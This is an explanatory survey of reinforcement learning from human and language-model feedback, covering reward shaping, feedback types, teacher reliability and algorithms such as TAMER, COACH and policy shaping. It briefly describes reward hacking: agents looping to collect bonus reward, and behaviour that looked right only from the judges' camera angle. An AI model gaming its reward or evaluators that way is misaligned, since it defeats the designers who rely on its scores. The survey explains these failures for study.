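# Using human and language-model feedback to train reinforcement learning agents

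## How a reinforcement learning agent learns, and where feedback can enter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. When the agent acts, its environment (a game, a physics simulator, a table with a robot arm on it) changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that is higher when things go well. The agent isn't shown the right move, but over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that led to high rewards. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) lists several practical uses, including magnetic control of plasma in nuclear fusion, steering stratospheric balloons and managing a power grid.

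The reward has to arrive often enough for the agent to learn from it, and it has to measure the right thing. In large environments, one or both conditions often fail. People can then supply what is missing by rating the agent's behaviour, comparing clips of it, telling the agent which action to take, demonstrating the task, or taking over the controls. Large language models (LLMs), and vision-language models (VLMs) that also read images or video, can now do several of these jobs, and they can write the reward as program code.

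### States, actions and returns

A *state* is a complete description of the environment at one moment, and an *action* is something the agent can do in it. The agent's *policy*, usually a neural network, gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. After each action the environment moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a single number. One attempt from start to finish is an *episode*. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards in it, with later ones discounted: a reward that comes t steps later counts for γ^t of its face value, where the *discount factor* γ is a number a little below 1. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the agent's aim as finding the policy that maximises

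$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\gamma^3 r_3+\cdots\big]$$

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on. The rule that assigns a reward to each action in each state is the *reward function*. E is the average over the randomness in both the policy and the environment. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward of 1 is worth 0.82 from twenty steps away and about 0.05 from three hundred. In many environments the agent receives only an *observation* of part of the state, such as a camera image.

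A *value function* estimates the return the agent can expect from a given state, which makes it possible to judge an action before the episode ends. A *policy-gradient method* adjusts the policy network directly, making actions that turned out better than expected more probable and the others less probable. The most familiar one is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which caps how much an update can gain by moving the policy away from the version that gathered the data. The cap applies to the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025). With the usual setting of 0.2, an update gains nothing from pushing that ratio above 1.2 for a good action or below 0.8 for a bad one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes PPO's popularity to its simple implementation and stable training, but notes that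 it is not always the most sample-efficient method, so others may need fewer steps in the environment.

A *replay buffer* stores past steps so that the algorithm can train on them repeatedly. PPO doesn't use one because it discards its data after a few passes. This difference matters for feedback because a replay buffer can also hold steps that the agent didn't produce.

### A key, a door and a goal

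A convenient running example is *Door Key*, from the Farama Foundation's MiniGrid collection of small grid worlds. The agent must pick up a key, use it to unlock a door and walk to a green goal square. It has seven actions: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens the door) and done. Drop and done have no use here. The agent gets a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed) for reaching the goal and 0 if it fails. Picking up the key and opening the door earn nothing. In the 8×8 version, the two rooms together fill a square six cells on a side. The positions of the wall, door, key and agent change from episode to episode, according to *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021), so memorising one route doesn't work.

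A new agent has not yet learned what anything in its environment is for, so it acts more or less at random. If a short solution takes 20 actions, an agent that picks evenly among seven actions at each step will produce that exact sequence with probability 7⁻²⁰, or about one in 8 × 10¹⁶.

That figure is far too pessimistic, because many sequences reach the goal and the agent may wander for much longer than 20 steps. *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) counts all the possible paths on an open grid with five actions. After t steps there are 5^t equally likely paths, and the chance of being on a given cell is the share of those paths that end there. But wandering only gets the agent to the right place. Once it faces the key, each random action has a one-in-seven chance of picking it up, and once it faces the door with the key in hand, each has a one-in-seven chance of opening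 it. These two steps alone lower the chance of success by a factor of 49, and they have to happen in the right order.

The odds of reaching a reward by acting at random also fall very fast with distance. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) considers a chain of N states in which one of two actions leads forward, the other ends the episode, and only the last state carries a reward. A random agent reaches that state with probability 2^−(N−1), which for 20 states is one episode in 524,288. The key-and-door world is easier, since a wrong turn there does not end the episode. But *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) finds that the number of samples needed still grows exponentially with distance in a grid with a reward only at the goal. An agent that usually takes the action it currently estimates to be best, and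 sometimes acts at random, needs on the order of A^H samples, where A is the number of actions and H the number of steps to the goal.

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained PPO on the goal-only reward for 3,000 episodes with each of ten random seeds. The agent's final success rate was 99.8% on a 5×5 grid but 2.3% on an 8×8 grid with the same rules and the same seven actions. They also tried adding an *intrinsic reward*, a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. At the best of three bonus strengths, the agent reached a success rate of 100% on the smaller grid and 0.9% on the larger one.

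Larger observations also make learning harder, because the agent can learn less from the rare random walk that succeeds. The odds of success stay the same. The MiniGrid agent observes 147 numbers, three for each tile in a 7 × 7 grid, while one colour frame of an Atari game holds about 100,000. *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2024) describes a double task in which the agent has to find out which parts of the observation deserve attention while it is still finding out what to do. The agent has to learn both from the same few rewards.

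### Two reasons to ask for feedback

In the key-and-door world, the designer knows exactly what success is and can detect it with a line of code, but the agent seldom succeeds. Hints along the way help a great deal. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning* considers a grid with small "breadcrumb" rewards on the route, placed so that the agent is never more than B steps from the next one. The difficulty then depends on B, which can be small, and much less on the full distance H. In the same analysis, breadcrumbs that lead away from the goal make the difficulty exponential again.

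For many tasks, nobody can write down the reward, or at least not well. Yu and colleagues give the example of a simulated walker, whose reward adds terms for staying upright and moving forward and subtracts a penalty for effort. An expert has to guess those terms and their weights, and a bad guess can lead to *reward hacking*, where the agent scores high on the reward it is given but fails the task the designer intended.

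Two reasonable sets of hand-written rewards for the same tasks can lead to very different results. Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, has had two sets of *dense* rewards, which give the agent a number at every step. The later set replaced the earlier one with little documentation. McLean and colleagues trained the same learning methods on both. On the same ten tasks, PaCo had a success rate of 26.2% with the older rewards and 73.6% with the newer ones, while Soft Modularization rose only from 71.4% to 84.9%. The people who wrote these rewards also had a simulator that reports where every object is. *Unlocking Generalization for Robotics via Modularity and Scale* (2025), a robotics thesis, calls such rewards unrealistic for the physical world, where the true state is not available to compute them from.

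When the reward is sparse but correct, feedback serves as a hint. A bad hint slows learning, but the reward still measures whether the agent reaches the goal, which exposes the mistake. When no reward has been written, the feedback defines the task. Any mistakes in it become part of what the agent aims for, and there may be no independent score to check them against.

When rewards are sparse, it is now also possible to avoid training the agent by reinforcement learning. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex the source code of an environment and had it write the policy as an ordinary program. On benchmarks that included MiniGrid, these programs matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning with far less experience. But the source code contains the reward function, so the main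 result is most useful to a designer who already has one. A physical environment such as a real kitchen also has no source code to give the coding agent.

### Where feedback can enter

Feedback can enter most directly through the reward. In the key-and-door world, someone could add a bonus of 0.2 for picking up the key. This is *reward shaping*, and one variety, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policy unchanged. If there is no existing reward to add to, a *reward model* can supply one. This is a network that learns to score behaviour from people's or language models' judgments.

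Feedback can also influence which action the agent chooses. For example, an adviser who sees the agent facing the key says "pick up", and the agent either follows the advice or becomes more likely to take that action. In an *intervention*, the person controls the agent for a few steps and then returns control to it.

Feedback can also enter through the training data. A person solves the grid a dozen times, and the recordings go into the replay buffer or serve as examples for the policy to copy before trial and error begins. In the extreme case, the agent learns from recordings alone. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent for the building game Minecraft trained on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. It practised inside a learned simulation of the game and never played the game itself during training. In testing,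 it obtained a diamond in 0.7% of episodes.

Finally, feedback can set the goals that the agent pursues as it explores. A language model that reads a description of the grid might propose "get the key" and then "open the door", and the agent practises each in turn. Dreamer 4 similarly depended on a fixed sequence of intermediate tasks, which it followed at test time on the way to the diamond.

The harm done by wrong feedback depends on where it enters. A wrong reward bonus changes what the agent is trying to maximise, whereas wrong advice about an action mostly wastes steps, as long as the environment's reward still defines the objective and the advice eventually stops.

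### The environments

Most experiments with feedback use a few games and simulators. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) turned the games of the Atari 2600, a 1977 console, into a test-bed. DQN, an early deep-learning agent, later beat human-level play in 29 of 49 such games, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

For simulated robots, researchers usually use MuJoCo, a physics engine for jointed bodies, or Isaac Gym, which runs thousands of copies of a robot in parallel on one graphics processor. *Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021) took under four minutes to train a simulated humanoid to run, using 4,096 copies at once. The simulator ran roughly 200,000 steps a second. A person who answered one query (one request for feedback) every second, each about a single step, would judge one step in 200,000, which is why so much of the research is about getting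 more learning from each answer.

Crafter is a two-dimensional simplification of Minecraft with 22 achievements, from collecting wood to mining a diamond. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) scores agents by a geometric mean of their success rates, which gives rare achievements more weight. Raising the success rate for diamonds from 0% to 1% adds about thirteen times as much to the logarithm used to compute the score as raising the rate for wood from 90% to 95%. In the original tests, human experts scored 50.5%, PPO 4.6% and random play 1.6%.

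NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of more than 50 levels and escape with it. In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) recommend the in-game score as a measure of progress, but note that expert players can win while keeping their score as low as possible. Rewarding an agent for its score therefore does not necessarily train it to win.

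| Environment | What the agent sees | What it can do | How success is scored | What makes it hard | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 7×7 nearby tiles, three numbers each | 7 actions | Share of episodes that reach the goal | Reward only at the end; steps in a fixed order; partial view | Farama Foundation; Wang and colleagues |
| Atari | Colour screen, 160×210 pixels | 18 joystick actions | Game score, often against human play | Large images; very rare rewards in some games | *The Arcade Learning Environment* |
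| MuJoCo | 11 to 17 numbers in four common tasks | 2 to 6 continuous numbers | Return, or distance to a target | Balance and coordination; dense rewards that need careful weighting | Wang and colleagues |
| Isaac Gym | Positions and velocities of joints and objects | 6 to 21 continuous numbers, such as joint torques | Return, or successes in a row | Many joints; contacts that form and break | Makoviychuk and colleagues |
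| Meta-World | 39 numbers: gripper, objects, goal | 4 numbers: hand movement and grip | Mean success rate over tasks | 50 different skills; two incompatible reward versions | McLean and colleagues |
| Crafter | 64×64 colour image that includes the inventory | 17 actions | Geometric mean over 22 achievements | A new world each episode; long chains of tools; hunger and monsters | Hafner |
| NetHack | Map of symbols, text messages, inventory | 93 actions | In-game score, as a stand-in for winning | Tens of thousands of turns; chance; hundreds of items and monsters | Küttler and colleagues |
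| Minecraft | Raw pixels | Mouse and keyboard | Success rate for each item up to a diamond | About 24,000 actions to a diamond for a practised human | Hafner and colleagues |
| Real robot arms | Camera images and joint readings | Arm and gripper movements | A person or a detector judges success | Risk of damage; resetting the scene; no automatic reward | Hafner and colleagues; Makoviychuk and colleagues |

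## Choosing what kind of feedback to ask for

Kinds of feedback differ in how much information they provide per minute of the teacher's time and in what the teacher, the person giving the feedback, needs to know.

### What each kind asks of the teacher

To give a rating, the teacher watches one attempt and scores it. This takes little skill, because they have to recognise good behaviour but not produce it. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries at most one *bit*, the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. A score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits. Ratings can carry far less than these limits. If one episode in fifty succeeds, a label of "success" or "failure" carries 0.14 bits on average, because the label is nearly always "failure".

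Ratings also drift. A score has no fixed reference, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) points out, so teachers have to keep their own ratings consistent from one attempt to the next. People also tend to reward and punish an agent relative to what they expected of it, so they may praise an attempt on the first day and give a similar one a thumbs-down on the third.

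In a comparison, the teacher judges two clips against each other and picks the better one, which most people find easier than scoring. But the teacher has to watch both clips to give at most one bit of information, or about half a bit if they pick wrongly one time in ten. With so little information per answer, the reward model can learn to reward some incidental feature of the preferred clips. The clips also have to be comparable. In the key-and-door world, one agent may look better only because its key was closer.

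A demonstration carries far more information. A recording of 20 actions, each chosen from seven, can hold up to 56 bits. But the teacher has to be able to do the task using the agent's own controls, which is much harder with a robot arm than with a keyboard. Kaufmann and colleagues list further drawbacks: many different rewards can explain the same recording, an agent that learns from recordings struggles to outperform the person who made them, and people do not always demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

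To give a correction, the teacher watches the agent's attempt and supplies a better version, or intervenes while the agent is acting. This focuses the teacher's effort on the agent's mistakes, but the teacher needs the patience to watch and the skill to do better. The designer also has to decide how much of the behavior around a correction should change too. Someone who pushes a robot arm away from a vase probably also wants the arm to move differently just before and after the push.

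Action advice is a single step of a demonstration and carries up to 2.8 bits of information when there are seven possible actions. The teacher must know the best action in the given state and the agent's name for it ("toggle", not "open the door"). This is easy in a grid world but nearly impossible for a simulated humanoid with 21 joint torques. Advice that arrives late can become attached to the wrong state.

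Feedback in words takes the teacher the least effort. Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi consider natural language the more informative form of feedback, since people can use it to express whatever they know. How much of that reaches the agent depends on the program that interprets the words. An agent can obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still forever. In experiments that Kaufmann and colleagues review, language taught complex concepts better than demonstrations did. The results also suggest that instructions work better for short tasks and descriptions for longer ones.

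Some errors occur with every kind of feedback. People get tired, give too much weight to the beginning and end of a clip, and let earlier examples influence their later answers. They can also judge only what they see. In one experiment, an agent learned behaviour that looked right only from the judges' camera angle.

### Every answer as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats all these kinds of feedback as choices from a set of options, which makes it possible to combine them. In a comparison, the options are the two clips. In a demonstration, they are all the ways the person could have done the task. When someone switches a robot off, the options are to switch it off or leave it running.

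The reward applies to behaviour, and an off switch or a sentence is not behaviour. A *grounding function* ψ therefore maps each option to the behaviour it stands for. Switching off stands for "what the robot did so far, followed by staying still", and leaving it alone stands for the path it was about to take. If C is the set of options and r the reward the person has in mind, the probability that they choose option c is

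$$P(c\mid r)=\frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'\in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

The number β describes how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and the larger β is, the more often they choose the best option. If one clip is worth 1 and another 0, a person with β = 1 picks the better clip 73% of the time, and one with β = 5 picks it 99% of the time. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. To learn from an answer, the designer starts with a set of candidate rewards and raises the probability of those that make the answer likely. The designer can use different kinds of answers to update the same set.

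The agent can also use the formula to choose which kind of feedback to request next, by picking the kind it expects to narrow down the candidate rewards most. Jeon and colleagues tried this with demonstrations and comparisons in eight grid worlds. Demonstrations were better to request at first, when the agent knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better later, for refining its estimate. But the simulated teacher never made a mistake.

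A person's choice of which kind of feedback to give can also be informative. In another grid world, a simulated person could either correct the robot's path or switch it off. When every possible correction led through lava, the person switched the robot off, and a learner that took into account the available corrections assigned a higher probability to lava being bad. However, when the person chose between the two kinds at random, treating the choice as informative made the learner's estimates worse.

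### When teachers differ in skill

The formula depends on β, which many methods set to 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, instead estimated it from 20 answers about rewards they already knew. For error-prone simulated teachers, this gave much better estimates of the reward than the default. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If a teacher mistakenly picks a clip that is worse by 2 units, a learner that assumes β = 1 gives that answer a probability of about one in eight under the true reward. With β = 5, the probability is about one in 22,000, so one mistake nearly rules out the true reward.

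Their results also show that the advice to begin with demonstrations depends on how reliable the teacher is. The learner got more information from demonstrations than from comparisons when teachers were reliable, but more from comparisons when teachers were very unreliable, even when β was the same for both types of feedback. A designer usually can't measure β by calibration, because that requires a task whose reward is already known.

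A single β per teacher may still be too simple, since someone who knows how a robot should walk may know nothing about how it should grip. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let β depend on the clips being compared. They simulated four teachers, each reliable in a different region, and trained agents with PEBBLE, a method that learns a reward from comparisons. Sending each query to the most reliable teacher instead of a random one raised the mean final return from 259 to 890 on a walking task. On a pole-balancing task it rose from 396 to 756, but that gain is much less certain because the standard deviations were above 330 over five runs. Their program looked up each teacher's true reliability, which is impossible with people, so these results show what perfect selection might gain. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues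 (2023) add the cost of asking each teacher and propose an algorithm that chooses whom to ask.

The view works less well when feedback has problems other than unreliability. A low β describes a teacher who makes random errors, but two experts may disagree because they want different things, and averaging their answers could produce a reward that neither would accept. The formula also assumes that the person has a fixed reward in mind. Psychological research that Kaufmann and colleagues cite suggests that people often form their preferences while answering, so the wording and order of the questions can change the result. The set of options the person considered is also a guess, because a demonstrator who ignored a shortcut may never have noticed it.

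Estimating β helps with some of this. Ghosal and colleagues found that a fitted value improved reward estimates even when people's errors were systematic.

### Six kinds compared in simulation

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), using simulated teachers in ten environments: six MuJoCo robots, one Meta-World task and three driving tasks. They simulated ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. They derived the ratings and comparisons from the ground-truth reward, and took the demonstrations and corrections from agents already trained on it. Each "description" was a cluster of similar states and actions with its average reward, rather than a sentence.

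For each kind of feedback, they trained a reward model on 10,000 examples and then trained a new agent on that model's scores. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally worked best, though demonstrations worked best on Swimmer, a snake-like robot. Ordinary comparisons, the usual choice, had no general advantage. In three environments, agents trained with some kinds of feedback did as well as agents trained on the ground-truth reward, but on Swimmer and the four-legged Ant the results fell well short.

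The success of descriptions is weak evidence about what to ask a person for. Each description gave the reward model an accurate number for a type of situation, and no person could supply 10,000 of those. Even 10,000 comparisons would take about 28 hours at ten seconds each. When Metz and colleagues reduced the number of examples, comparisons held up relatively well, while ratings and descriptions did noticeably worse. They caution that the way they reduced the data may have put ratings and descriptions at a disadvantage. Still, a designer who can collect only a few hundred answers has more reason to choose comparisons than the main results suggest.

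Noise in the feedback gave descriptions a further advantage, because reward models built from ratings and comparisons lost more of their agreement with the ground-truth reward as the errors grew. Reward models built from demonstrations agreed with it less to begin with but changed little. The agents often did well despite the noise, and moderate noise in the corrections sometimes improved them, perhaps because it stopped the reward model from relying on tiny differences between clips. Agreement with the ground-truth reward predicted the agents' final performance poorly. It was high on Ant, where agents did badly, and lower on Humanoid, where some came close to expert level.

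Combining kinds of feedback can help, but including all of them can dilute the good ones. Averaging all six reward models matched the best single kind on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, but did no better than the average single kind on Walker2d. In an earlier trial on HalfCheetah, corrections were the weakest kind, and every pair that excluded them did better than either of its members alone.

### What real teachers add

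Human teachers, unlike simulated ones, can get bored or hold back an opinion. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked for studies that had real people teach robots and measured the effects on both. Of 199 records from 2020 to 2025, they kept 20. Ten of these had fewer than 25 participants, and the few larger studies did not recruit the people who would work with the robots. Only one study measured how safe people felt.

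One experiment compared asking people for feedback at set points with letting them choose when to give it. In virtual reality, 44 people sorted crates beside a humanoid robot and indicated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down whether it kept enough distance. For 21 of them, the question appeared after every third crate the robot delivered. The other 23 opened it whenever they wanted. The first group gave more answers, 9.2 on average against 5.2, with no clear difference in mental effort. However, 93% of the first group's answers were positive, compared with 78% of the second group's.

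Afterwards, everyone filled in a questionnaire about how safe they had felt. Among people who chose when to give feedback, each extra unit on the safety scale multiplied the odds of a thumbs-up by about 2.9. Among those who gave it on request, the multiplier was about 1.07, almost no relationship. On the log-odds scale, the difference between these two effects was 1.0, with a 95% credible interval from 0.13 to 1.9, so the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

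Coroiu and colleagues' estimates don't support their further suggestion that self-timed answers were more sensitive to the robot coming too close. The interval for the difference includes zero (−0.01 to 0.35), and the estimated link between physical threat and a thumbs-down is close to zero in the self-timed group.

The prompts may have drawn too much approval because they appeared just as the robot finished a delivery. The participants worked at the researchers' own institute, and no agent learned from their answers, so the study doesn't show whether self-timed feedback trains a better robot. Four more people gave no feedback and were left out, so a designer who relies on self-timed feedback has to expect that some people will give none.

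### Matching the request to the teacher

| What the teacher can do | What to ask for | Why | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only recognise success | Success-or-failure labels; comparisons if they can also tell which of two failures came closer | Neither needs skill at the controls. Comparisons stay informative while almost every attempt fails, and they held up relatively well with few answers in the tests by Metz and colleagues | Clips that start from different situations; behaviour that only looks right from one camera |
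| Perform the task | A few demonstrations, then comparisons; corrections or action advice where the agent keeps failing | Demonstrations narrow down the reward fastest at first, and comparisons refine it, as Jeon and colleagues found | Clumsy demonstrations. With an unreliable teacher, start with comparisons, as the results of Ghosal and colleagues suggest |
| Only describe the task | Instructions for a short task; a description of the desired result for a long one | Words can convey goals that the teacher cannot act out | Behaviour that fits the words but not the intention, such as standing still to stay out of the water |

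## Turning ratings and action advice into a learning signal

Suppose someone watches the agent in the key-and-door world and presses a "good" button when it picks up the key. The training program receives a 1 and the time of the press. How the program should update the policy depends on what the person meant. They might want the agent to earn as many presses as it can, or they might mean that they would approve of the same move next time, that the agent did better than usual, or that picking up the key was the correct action. Each interpretation has its own algorithm, and the algorithms behave differently when the person reacts late or stops praising the agent.

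### Ratings as extra reward

The simplest rule adds each rating to the environment's reward. But if every pickup earns 0.2, the agent can keep picking up and dropping the key indefinitely. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a hundred steps of this give a discounted return of about 6.4, more than the maximum of 1 for reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist similarly rode in loops to collect a bonus meant to guide it towards a goal.

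Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for states that look closer to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

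$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big]+\cdots=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and last states appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the designer sets the potential to 0 at the end of the episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't influence its starting state, so the bonuses change every policy's return by the same amount and don't affect which policy is best.

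In the key-and-door world, let Φ be 1 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. Picking up the key then gives a bonus of 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99. Dropping it on the next step gives −1, which is discounted to −0.99, so the two cancel. Each step spent holding the key gives −0.01, and the end of the episode removes the rest of the bonus. The bonus still helps early in training, because the agent can get it before it has ever reached the goal.

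Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus can change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number does not change the best policy. Reward code can break the condition whether a person or a language model writes it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most tests of the method used grid worlds and other small systems, and that robotics has mostly kept to ordinary bonuses despite the guarantee.

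People's ratings seldom fit the formula. To fit it, someone who praises the pickup would have to criticise the drop by exactly the right amount. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, point out that the penalty for causing a problem would also have to exceed all the praise the agent later earns for fixing it, or the agent would gain reward overall by causing problems and fixing them.

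### Ratings as a forecast of the person's judgment

TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") avoids these loops because the agent doesn't add up ratings over time. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, reason that an attentive person has already considered an action's consequences before rating it, so the agent only has to learn how the person would rate each action.

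At each step, a TAMER agent does the following:

1. It predicts the person's rating Ĥ(s, a) for every action a available in the current state s.
2. It takes the action with the highest prediction.
3. If the person gives a rating h, it computes the error h − Ĥ(s, a) and adjusts the model to make that error smaller.
4. If the person gives no rating, it leaves the model alone, because they may have looked away or gone home satisfied.

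The agent never acts at random to explore. If the person keeps criticising an action, its predicted rating falls until another action has a higher one, and the agent tries that action instead. This works as long as the person recognises bad actions.

Knox and Stone had nine people use ratings to train agents to play Tetris, and reported each person's third attempt. By the third game, the agents were clearing 65.89 lines on average. A conventional learner with published Tetris results was clearing about 5 lines by then and needed 120 games to reach 50. But most of the trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further, whereas the best automatic methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

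The gain was smaller in Mountain Car, where a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build up speed. Nineteen people trained agents on this task. On average, their agents did better in the first five episodes than a conventional learner tuned for long-run performance, and about as well afterwards. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

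### Ratings as a comparison with the agent's usual behaviour

A TAMER agent treats the rating of an action as a fixed fact about that action. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this assumption by asking people on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a grid quickly without walking through certain cells. In the first two of three rounds, some people saw it behave badly, some saw it take a mediocre route that avoided those cells but wasn't the shortest, and some saw it take the best route. In the last round, everyone saw it take the mediocre route.

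People rated the same step differently depending on what the dog had done earlier. On a scale from −50 to 50, they gave the first step of the last round an average of 9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been mediocre all along and −10.8 if it had been good. The account of the experiment does not give the number of participants.

MacGlashan and colleagues therefore interpret a rating as an estimate of the action's *advantage*:

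$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

V is the value function of the agent's policy π, and Q is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and then follows π. Suppose the best route is worth 1, the mediocre one 0.6 and the bad one 0. The mediocre route then has an advantage of 0.6 for a dog that always takes the bad route, and −0.4 for a dog that always takes the best one.

The dog experiment supports only part of this model. A dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of zero, but people rated the mediocre dog that didn't change at −18.3, at least as harshly as the dog that got worse. They may have been punishing the unchanging dog for ignoring two rounds of feedback.

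Policy-gradient methods already use an estimate of the advantage to decide how much to change the policy. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) puts the person's rating f in its place:

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,f\,\nabla_{\theta}\log\pi_{\theta}(a\mid s)$$

Here θ stands for the numbers that define the policy, and α sets the size of the change. A positive rating makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges if every rating exactly equals the advantage. A person can't meet that condition because they would have to know the agent's probabilities, and in practice they guess the policy from watching the agent.

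One of the co-authors used COACH to teach a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, five behaviours, such as following a ball and driving back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. Each took less than two minutes to teach. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that combined several skills. This is more a demonstration than a measurement, because the only trainer knew how the algorithm worked.

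### Ratings as evidence that an action is right

In policy shaping, a rating is a vote on whether the action was correct. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, assume that each vote is right with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" votes for an action minus the number of "wrong" votes, the probability that the action is a good one is

$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

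With C = 0.8, one "right" gives a probability of 0.8, two give 0.94, and one "right" and one "wrong" cancel out to 0.5. With C = 0.5, the votes are random, so the probability stays at 0.5 however many there are.

The agent also learns action probabilities from the environment's reward, and it multiplies these by the probabilities from the person's feedback. Suppose the person has approved "pick up" twice and has not commented on the other six actions, and the agent's own experience favours none of the seven. After rescaling, the agent picks up the key 24% of the time. Griffith and colleagues also assume that each state has only one right action, so praise for one action counts against all the others, which raises the figure to 73%.

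Tests of policy shaping used a simulated teacher in small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger. When the teacher commented on every action and was always right, policy shaping achieved 77% of the possible improvement over an agent without a teacher in Pac-Man and 45% in Frogger, compared with 54% and 11% for adding the ratings to the reward. When the teacher commented half the time and was right in 80% of cases, policy shaping scored higher in Frogger (22% against 5%) but lower in Pac-Man (13% against 17%).

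Overestimating C sped up learning in these games, but overestimating a teacher's reliability did the most harm in the reward-learning experiments of Ghosal and colleagues. The results probably differ because the game-playing agents also had the environment's reward to correct them. Griffith and colleagues still warn that setting C too high can leave the agent with a poor policy if comments are rare.

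Cederborg and colleagues then tried the method with 26 human teachers, who judged videos of Pac-Man on two boards. The agents trained for 1,000 games using those judgments.

| Teacher | Average score, board 2 | Average score, board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated | 444 | 372 |
| Human | 462 | 413 |

People did better than the simulated teacher because it counted only one way of winning as correct and criticised every other. The published margins of error for the human teachers, about 1 point on board 2 and 4 on board 3, are too narrow because they were calculated as if 780 training runs were independent, although the runs came from only 26 people.

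### When the praise stops

Trainers often give less feedback as training goes on. They may be tired, or they may see no reason to keep praising something the agent already does well. The algorithms differ in what they predict once the agent has learned an action:

| What "good" means | Prediction for a learned action | If the person falls silent | If the person praises more faintly |
|---|---|---|---|
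| Extra reward | The same reward each time | The action seems to lose value, and the agent may abandon it | The same, but more slowly |
| TAMER: the person would approve again | The same rating each time | Nothing changes | The predicted rating falls, perhaps below that of another action |
| COACH: better than usual | Ratings shrink towards zero | Nothing changes | The action still becomes more likely |
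| Policy shaping: the action is right | "Right" with probability C whenever the person comments | The count of votes stays the same | The praise counts as one more "right" |

MacGlashan and colleagues showed that giving a TAMER agent less praise than before can undo what it has learned. They taught the TurtleBot to stay still near a ball by giving it many rewards in quick succession, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for staying, it drove forward. The single reward was much less than the model had predicted, so its prediction for staying fell below its prediction for driving.

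A teacher's silence can also carry information. The teachers in the Pac-Man experiment said nothing about 30% of the actions, and agents learned faster when the program counted silence as approval. That may not hold elsewhere, because the videos mostly showed better-than-random play, and a program that approved of everything in them did better than one that disapproved of everything. Telling people in advance that the agent would take silence as approval lowered the score from 462 to 447 on one board and from 413 to 371 on the other.

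### Advice about the next action

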